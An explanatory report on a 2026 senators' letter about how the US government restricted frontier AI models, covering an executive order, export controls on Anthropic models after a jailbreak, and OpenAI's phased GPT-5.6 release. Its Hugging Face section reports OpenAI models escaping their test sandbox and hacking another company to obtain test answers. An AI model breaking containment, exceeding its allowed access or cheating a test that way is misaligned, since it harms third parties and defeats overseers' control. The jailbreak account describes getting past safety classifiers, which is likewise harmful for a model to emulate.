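# The August 2026 letter from five Senate Democrats on restricting access to advanced AI models

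## Events that led to the letter

On August 3, 2026, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior Trump administration officials about how the government restricts access to advanced AI models. The senators were Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Mark Warner of Virginia, Adam Schiff of California, Mark Kelly of Arizona and Chris Coons of Delaware. They asked for an answer within 30 days on the standards, legal powers and officials behind such decisions, and urged the administration to work with Congress on a public set of rules. The letter, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, went to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, White House chief of staff Susan Wiles, science and technology director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

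The dispute concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The models in question came from two American companies, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Customers normally use these models over the internet and never hold a copy, so the company can switch a model off for everyone within hours. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained parameters, which anyone can download and run and nobody can take back. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which is why China comes up in nearly every argument about restricting American models.

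The immediate worry in Washington was hacking. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who want to exploit them. Developers therefore train models to refuse dangerous requests and run smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that monitor conversations and block any that look harmful. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what these safeguards should prevent.

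Until June 2026, the government got early access to new models mainly through agreements with individual companies. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) described agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major Anthropic and OpenAI models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for disclosing the results to the public, and they did not cover other frontier developers. The Commerce Department also had a much blunter tool in export controls, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. These rules allow it to require a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign nationals.

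Nearly everything that the senators complained about happened in the 60 days between an executive order and the deadline that it set.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary review of advanced models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
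| June 26 | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| August 1 | Deadline for the voluntary review framework |

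### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign the order in May but backed out at the last minute. Gizmodo published the unsigned draft in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The draft would have let developers give the government access to certain models for up to 90 days before a wider release. Politico reported, according to Gizmodo, that Trump's adviser David Sacks had brought him the industry's objections the night before. These were that the companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters.

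Fortune (2026) reported that Trump signed a revised version on June 2, less than two weeks after the postponement. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) described it as a scaled-down version of the earlier plan. In section 3, which covers frontier models, the substantive change was the cut from 90 days to 30. The clause ruling out a licensing requirement, which administration officials later relied on heavily, had appeared word for word in the May draft.

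Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to do the job: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The section gave only a consulting role to the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days later.

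The departments' first task was to build a classified benchmarking process to test how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The tests are used to set a threshold, and a model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The label depends only on hacking ability, so it could exclude a model that raises alarm for another reason, such as its knowledge of biology. The order does not give a figure for the threshold. The departments may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but customers cannot work out in advance which models will pass the threshold.

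Next, the departments had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government can then jointly choose trusted partners, which are organisations that get the model before the public to use in strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

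The 30 days in the order are counted back from a model's release to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public gets it, so a public release could come well over a month after the government first sees the model. News reports tended to simplify this timing. Fortune, for example, described a review of up to a month before public release.

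Under the disclaimer in clause 3(c), nobody may read section 3 as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority a department already has by law, and export controls rest on a statute, not on this order. The disclaimer therefore did not stop the Commerce Department from using its export control powers, however far they properly extend.

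The Congressional Research Service also noted that a voluntary review has gaps if a major developer declines to join, if officials set the criteria too narrowly, or if the review period is too short to find the risks.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was the public version. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block any question about computer security that did not look clearly safe, even though this blocked many harmless requests too.

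Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment, according to the wire report the Miami Herald published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

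Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A person close to the White House told Semafor that Amazon had informed the government (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official described hours of talks early that day in which the administration tried and failed to get the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic says the written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10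 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

Lutnick's directive was an is-informed letter, which notifies one company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs an export licence, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. This one required a licence before either model could reach any foreign destination or any foreign national, wherever that person was. It therefore covered deemed exports, in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States and the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. He relied partly on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the department had never used before, according to an expert whom Reuters consulted. Lawyers soon questioned whether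 export law covers remote access to a model.

The directive did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic shut both down for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time and the directive allowed no time to build one. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the ban also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. The company's other models stayed online.

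Officials gave more than one reason for the controls. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another official complained to Fox Business that the company had not taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei could be reached that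 day. The same official said the company had reported that he was at a wellness retreat, but a source close to Anthropic denied this and said its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

These reasons differ somewhat. Lutnick's letter is about who might get hold of the models, while the officials' remarks are mostly about how Anthropic behaved when they raised the problem.

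Anthropic argued on June 12 that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one particular behaviour, and not of a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of them. It added that other public models could do the same things without any bypass, and that recalls on such grounds, if applied across the industry, would essentially halt new releases. It still said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

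By June 30 Anthropic had test results supporting its argument. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but its claim names the models and is specific enough for others to check. The officials' public remarks about the jailbreak included no claim that specific. Anthropic's first account, on June 12, was incomplete because it mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws and left out the exploit code, which Anthropic mentioned only in the later post.

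Many people in the industry suspected another motive for the June directive. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) notes that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk." Sacks denied that the directive had anything to do with that dispute.

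More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the department in an open letter on June 14 to lift the restrictions. On June 18 Lutnick received a letter from the House with questions about his legal authority and whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute describes (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the directive had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

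Meanwhile Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent another letter, which Axios saw and reported on in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without an export licence. Fable 5 remained under export controls. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government knew exactly who would be using it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

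Four days later he withdrew the June 12 controls altogether. In his letter, according to DW, citing Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not meet those commitments.

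Anthropic made a modest technical fix by training a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. If that is right about the old safeguards, the recall of the first version is harder to explain. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 was back only for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest of its Glasswing partners.

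### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House offices of Cairncross and Kratsios asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that week and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

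OpenAI complied but objected publicly. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI previewed three versions of GPT-5.6, the strongest called Sol. Around 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation and was taking a "short-term step" toward a broad release. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the users and cyber defenders who need them.

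OpenAI also published its own risk assessment. In tests on the code of two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, which left it below the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's internal safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for releasing Sol in phases.

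No is-informed letter required OpenAI to agree to the request. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so it is hard to say how free the choice was.

CAISI then did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light for a broad launch (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official cited the executive order and said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

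According to Smillie in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (2026), OpenAI itself spoke of a green light. Altman said in a television interview that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials, but he did not say what they were. He said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The two accounts of the green light can both be literally true, because no rule required OpenAI to get permission, but it waited until it had what it took to be permission. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that the system is voluntary on paper but companies do not release a model without government approval.

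### The Hugging Face incident and the August deadline

The third episode was a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a large online library where developers share AI models and data. In mid-July the company disclosed that an AI agent was responsible, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models: GPT-5.6 Sol, by then on general release, and a more capable research prototype.

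OpenAI was testing the models' maximum hacking ability, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the classifiers that protect the public versions. The models got out of the isolated environment they were supposed to work in, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". The senators later wrote that the models did this without instructions. The models were not instructed to break into Hugging Face, but the test did include instructions to carry out difficult hacking tasks.

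Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, using a Chinese open-weight model in its response, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, in a statement quoted in Axios's *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A week later OpenAI said that it had deactivated the prototype, which it had never intended to release, and that its models had also got into a small number of accounts on other services. Both parties were concerned about the breach, and in September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into it, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI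 startup* (2026).

The system that the administration was building was poorly suited to preventing this kind of breach. Officials had spent June worrying about outsiders who might jailbreak a released model, but in this case the developer itself had turned the safeguards down. The 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 is counted back from a planned release to partners, so it would not have begun for a prototype that was never going to be released. Weeks of government testing before Sol's public launch did not prevent the incident either.

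The departments had until August 1 to finish the benchmark and the framework. Politico found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent edits. On Monday, August 3, the administration announced that it had met the deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not disclose what was in the document, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The five senators sent their letter the same day.

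## What the five senators argued and asked

Gillibrand led the letter. She and the other four senators argued for public rules and asked officials nine questions about how they were making decisions in the meantime.

### The senators and the officials

Three of the five sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. Warner is its vice chair and senior Democrat, and Gillibrand and Kelly are members. Kelly had also written AI provisions into the committee's annual bill, according to the Gila Herald's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 17* (2025) lists Gillibrand and Kelly on Armed Services, Coons on Foreign Relations and Judiciary, and Schiff on Judiciary. Warner also sits on the Banking Committee, which handles export controls, but its senior Democrat, Elizabeth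 Warren of Massachusetts, did not sign. This is mostly a national security group, and the letter has almost nothing about jobs, privacy or consumers.

Four of the five had already written to AI companies about military uses of their models. Warner, Coons, Gillibrand and Kelly sent those letters on March 25, 2026, with Tim Kaine of Virginia and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. Senator Warner's office (2026) published the letters, and *Gillibrand, Colleagues Press For Answers On AI Companies' Engagements With DOD* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, lists the recipients as xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. The senators asked whether the companies had trained or tested models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, or for bulk surveillance of Americans. They also criticised the Pentagon for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and argued that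 imposing such a sanction on such weak grounds would make allies uncertain about American companies.

The August letter applied much the same argument to export controls. Four of its five signatories had publicly taken Anthropic's side in an earlier dispute with the administration. That is a reason to compare their account of what happened in June with other accounts, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

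The letter's six addressees included the officials behind the June restrictions. Of the three departments in charge of the review framework, the senators wrote only to Bessent's Treasury, not to War or Homeland Security. They also did not write to the director of the NSA, although they asked others what the agency does.

### The argument

The senators accepted that the danger is real. In the text that Senator Schiff's office published, they wrote that frontier models can strengthen cyber defence, science and military readiness but may also make hacking and foreign espionage easier. They gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example and wrote that, after it, the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge." Near the end, they added the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

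They also conceded that officials "may have been responding to real security concerns" in June, and they wrote that any future rules should let the government act quickly against genuine risks. They did not claim that the directive was illegal or that the jailbreak was harmless. They objected that even a justified restriction does damage when people outside the government cannot tell what triggered it or what would end it. The senators also complained on Congress's behalf, arguing that because export control powers come from Congress, the executive branch must keep Congress fully informed about their use.

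The senators predicted damage from ordinary business caution. A bank that builds its software around one model has a serious problem if the model disappears overnight, as Fable 5 did on June 12, so it will spend some money to avoid that risk even if another shutdown is unlikely. The senators expected some customers to keep American models out of important work and some allies to doubt that the models would be available when needed. They also thought developers might delay releases or move resources away from frontier models.

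The senators argued that some of those customers would turn to Chinese models, which are cheap, easy to deploy and getting closer to American ones in performance. Open-weight models are especially attractive to such customers because no government can switch them off. The senators warned that a shift to Chinese models would expose users to censorship, espionage and intellectual property theft, and would weaken American companies.

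The senators concluded that the country needs a law and asked the administration to work with Congress on a framework that would be "public, durable, and technically grounded". This is the least developed step in their argument. Officials could reduce the uncertainty without Congress by publishing the framework or by having BIS issue a general rule. The best reason for a statute is probably durability, since a president can replace an executive order at any time. The senators evidently had this in mind, because they also asked about "any successor Order". They did not say what the law should contain, though Schiff later produced a bill.

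The letter cites no sources, unlike the March letters, which had footnotes. One of the two facts the senators offered for their claim about China was that the share price of a Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the Anthropic shutdown. They did not name the lab and said only that it was on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. Readers can't easily check the claim without a name or dates. A share price also reflects what investors expect, which may be quite different from what customers did.

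The other fact was that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because an American model's refusals got in the way. But those refusals came from a developer's safeguards, not from a government suspension. The senators tried to connect the two by suggesting that American labs were "overcorrecting" under pressure from an opaque government process. Anthropic's new classifier is stricter than the old one, which gives this some support. But Fable 5 was already refusing many harmless requests before the directive arrived, so government pressure explains at most part of the problem.

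The senators' account of June also favours Anthropic. They wrote that the undisclosed security concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding", without saying that this was Anthropic's own description, and they left out the exploit code that Fable 5 had written. They mentioned the limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26 but not its public release on July 9, which makes that restriction look more open-ended than it was.

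### Too passive and too heavy-handed

Most of the first coverage stayed close to the text. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* summarized the complaint as saying that the administration had alternated between being too passive over the Hugging Face break-in and overstepping with Anthropic. That is a fair reading but slightly stronger than what the senators wrote. They said the government cannot be passive, but they did not identify anything that officials had failed to do about OpenAI, which had disclosed its part in the incident only 13 days earlier.

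The two complaints are compatible in principle because they concern different dangers. Good rules could be stricter for companies that test dangerous models with safeguards off and more lenient for a company with a small, fixable jailbreak in a released product.

The senators wanted rules that are predictable but also let the government move fast when a risk is genuine, and these aims are harder to reconcile in practice. Officials would presumably say that they were moving fast on a genuine risk on June 12. To show that the officials overreacted, the senators would need a test for telling a serious danger from a minor one. They did not offer one and asked the administration to supply it.

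Their remedy is also poorly suited to the OpenAI incident. Most of the letter is about whether customers can count on access to released models, and reliable access would not have kept a research prototype inside its test environment. The senators touched on that problem only when they included "development" among the activities the government might restrict. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, addressed it more directly two days later, when he wrote to Bessent about federal oversight of models that companies have not released. His office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) cited the Hugging Face break-in as one reason for such oversight.

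Gillibrand was harsher in her own statement than in the letter. In her office's release, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), she called current policy "a disaster" and objected to "constantly changing dictates from the White House". The release from Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), had nearly the same text but no personal statement.

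The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) and MeriTalk, which covers government technology, gave plain summaries of the letter. Fortune covered both the letter and a closed-door meeting on August 4 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly attended. None of the offices that received the letter immediately answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

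### The nine questions

**Standards (questions 1 and 6).** In question 1, the senators asked for the public process and standards officials use to decide when a frontier model is dangerous enough to restrict. The question covered any restriction on development, release, export, use by foreign nationals, use by customers or continued deployment. A complete answer would list the dangers that qualify, explain how officials measure each one, and set out the steps from a first warning to a decision. Executive Order 14409 supplies only part of this, a classified test of hacking ability.

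The wording of question 1 lets officials avoid discussing export controls. The senators asked about restrictions "under the framework" that the executive order set up. Since that framework is voluntary, officials could truthfully reply that it restricts nothing.

In Question 6, which is harder to evade, the senators asked for the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions. They asked how officials distinguish among an isolated jailbreak, a weakness that the developer can repair, and a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and how officials will treat companies with comparable models alike. A complete answer would set out the response to each kind of problem and apply those rules to what happened in June. Officials would have to explain why they restricted Fable 5 but not the other models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, and why Mythos 5 came back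 first although it had fewer safeguards.

**Legal authority (questions 2 and 7).** In question 2, the senators asked which legal powers the administration plans to use and whether it will apply export controls to foreign nationals inside the United States. They also asked how such action fits with existing law, court decisions and the executive order. To answer fully, officials would have to name the provisions they rely on, explain why using a model over the internet counts as an export, and reconcile mandatory controls with an order that disclaims any licensing requirement.

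Question 7, probably the most pointed of the nine, concerns changes to a model that officials tell a company to make, formally or informally, including when they threaten export controls if the company refuses. The senators asked what the legal basis for such demands is and how officials record them. They cited the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records; the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them; and the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to keep records. A complete answer would list every change that officials sought from Anthropic and OpenAI, including those that Altman mentioned but did not describe, along with who asked for each, what they threatened and where the written record is.

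The export control statute gives the Commerce Department a partial reply. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* and the section after it require the department to keep licence records from the public unless the secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Congress also exempted most export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act. But these exceptions apply to actions under that statute, and they don't obviously cover the request to OpenAI, which officials made without a formal export control order.

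**Who decides and who may take part (questions 3 and 4).** In question 3 the senators asked which agencies and officials evaluate the risks and make the decisions. They listed the Commerce Department, CAISI, the NSA, CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the White House science office and the National Security Council. A complete answer would name one official responsible for each type of decision and whoever settles disagreements.

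The executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, does this only for the "covered frontier model" label, and the June restrictions came from other offices. CAISI tested models from both companies but had no permanent head that August, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

In Question 4, the senators asked whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, in what role and under what legal authority. If outsiders can take part, officials would need to say who picks them, whether they need a security clearance and whether they may publish their disagreements. Under the order, outsiders may see some results but have no stated role in producing them.

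**Notice and appeal (question 5).** The senators asked what a company can do when the government moves against its model. They listed the parts of a fair procedure:

- notice
- a chance to submit technical evidence
- protection for confidential business information
- time limits for decisions
- standards for emergency action
- ways to fix the problem
- reconsideration or appeal

A complete answer would be a timetable that gives the number of days for each step, who hears the appeal, and the conditions under which officials may act before holding the hearing. Anthropic had no such timetable in June. The question matters more because the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act removes the usual way to challenge an agency in court, and the executive order creates no rights that a company can enforce. So for now, a company's chance to be heard depends largely on what officials choose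 to offer.

**Effects on users and competitors (questions 8 and 9).** In question 8 the senators asked how the administration will avoid cutting off American customers, users in allied countries, operators of critical infrastructure, and foreign employees whom officials have judged not to be a risk. A complete answer might include a notice period, exemptions prepared in advance and a workable way to check nationality. Officials could also say whether a list of exempt organisations will be ready before the next emergency, since the Commerce Department improvised the one for Mythos 5.

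In question 9, the senators ask whether the administration thinks its treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI could push customers towards Chinese or other foreign models, and what it will do to prevent that. A useful answer would need figures on customers who left American suppliers or added a foreign one, and some way to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of price.

The law already requires the Commerce Department to give Congress part of that answer. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the commerce secretary must report by December 31 each year on export controls in the preceding fiscal year, including their impact on American scientific and technological leadership. The June controls fell in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, so the report due that December should cover them.

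### Why the senators could not compel a reply

The 30-day deadline fell in early September. The senators asked for an unclassified reply, "with a classified annex if necessary". Officials could explain the procedure in public and put the test results, the threshold and any intelligence in the annex, which removed secrecy as the simplest excuse for not replying.

The deadline had no legal force, however. Each chamber of Congress has the power to investigate and has delegated it to its committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), members who do not chair a committee cannot open an official investigation or issue a subpoena. Neither can a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, though all of them can ask for voluntary cooperation. Republicans held the Senate majority in August 2026, so none of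 the five chaired a committee.

The Justice Department took a stricter view during Trump's first term. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017) argued that a request from an individual member creates no duty to accommodate Congress's needs. Agencies could choose to reply, but their general policy was to provide only information that was already public or that anyone could get under the Freedom of Information Act.

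Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump that this was "nonsense", because every member needs information from the executive branch to do the job. *How the Senate Should Use the AG Nomination to Reclaim Congress's Authority* (Rapallo, 2026) reports that Grassley then held up the nominee to lead the office until the White House said the opinion was not a statement of policy and promised to do its best to answer all members. In 2019 the office wrote that agencies may give such requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration."

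Rapallo, a law professor and former Democratic committee staff director, adds that a chair's letter isn't binding either until a subpoena backs it up. Minority members can propose a subpoena, and they occasionally win the vote when members of the majority join them. Rapallo is right about enforcement, but a chair's request still carries a more credible threat of a subpoena. In either case, officials could lawfully leave the five senators' letter unanswered.

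Warren, the ranking minority member of the Banking Committee, probably had a stronger way to get information than a letter. The export control statute requires the department to give a committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" the information it has obtained under those controls if the chair or ranking minority member asks. Warner could have tried the same thing as vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, but he would have had to argue that export controls fall within its jurisdiction. The five signed only as senators and did not invoke the provision.

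The provision would not have given the senators everything they wanted. It covers information that the department holds under export control law, so it would not have reached the request to OpenAI, and it does not oblige officials to explain their future policy. Committee members also may not disclose confidential submissions unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest, so such records would have been of limited use to senators asking for public rules.

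Democrats pressed the White House again in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. After the November elections, John Hickenlooper of Colorado told Democratic leaders in a letter dated November 19 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) that the party could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and he urged the next majority leader to have a plan for AI regulation on the first day. With a majority in January 2027, Democrats would chair the committees and could put the same nine questions to officials under threat of subpoena.

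## The administration's review system and the case for it

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety. Less than a year and a half later, he signed Executive Order 14409, and the Congressional Research Service found some of its tasks similar to those in the revoked order. The work sped up in April 2026, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), after Anthropic strictly limited the release of its Mythos model and warned that the model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities. Officials have defended the resulting system mostly in short remarks to reporters, which make a better case together than any of them does alone.

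### The case for deciding model by model

Slow procedures are poorly suited to hacking threats. When a company releases a model that can write attack code, every customer gets that ability on the same day, and a month of hearings would give attackers a month to use it. As officials saw it on June 12, Fable 5 was already on the market, someone had found a way around its safeguards, and its developer would not withdraw it. Export controls let the Commerce Department act that afternoon and reverse course 18 days later, once Anthropic had made commitments about detecting and reporting misuse. A regulator tied to formal rulemaking would probably have been slower both to act and to reverse course.

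Anthropic also saw a danger and had held back its Mythos model in April. By August the evidence was stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that some of their models had escaped secure test environments and hacked other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that leading models were showing unprecedented deception and attacking systems on their own, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An official who had worried about hacking in June could reasonably feel vindicated, though these incidents happened during testing and did not involve a customer jailbreaking a released model.

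The argument for keeping the review voluntary is mostly about economic competition. Trump had put off signing the order because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. A voluntary review lets a company release a model unless somebody acts to stop it, whereas a licensing law makes the company wait for an official's approval, so a short-staffed agency can block a release just by being slow.

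A voluntary review may also give the government more information about the models. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face probing questions about how they built a model, what data they trained it on and the results of their own attack tests. Companies would presumably guard those details more closely from an agency that could refuse them a licence.

Officials and their allies have also argued that the technology is moving too fast for fixed rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said the models were "very complex" and that it was hard to have somebody come in and examine them. He praised the industry's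 "tremendous self-policing" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused AI.

The argument about speed is a good one for technical thresholds. Between June 9 and July 9, two companies released models that officials thought needed special handling. If Congress had written a test score into law that spring, it might have been useless by summer. But most of what the five senators asked for doesn't go out of date so quickly. Congress could leave the threshold to the NSA and still require a named decision-maker, written reasons and a deadline for appeals. It could also let officials act first in an emergency and hold a hearing afterwards. Executive Order 14409 already combines a fixed process with a threshold that officials can change, so the administration evidently thinks the two are compatible.

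Trump's reliance on law enforcement has a different weakness. The FBI can arrest someone who uses a model to rob a bank, but it is much less clear whom to arrest when a model breaks into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

### What the framework reportedly contains

On August 3, officials confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but confirmed little else, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Gioino (2026) noted in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that an official told Politico the administration was talking to "many more" industry partners than the three companies that had edited the July draft. The White House also confirmed that it would share the details only with the companies at the meeting, Gao reported.

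The meeting on August 4 was larger than early reports suggested. Gao wrote that more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, met behind closed doors with the Office of the National Cyber Director. Participants were still discussing that day whether they needed another meeting to settle details, even though the framework had been announced as final a day earlier.

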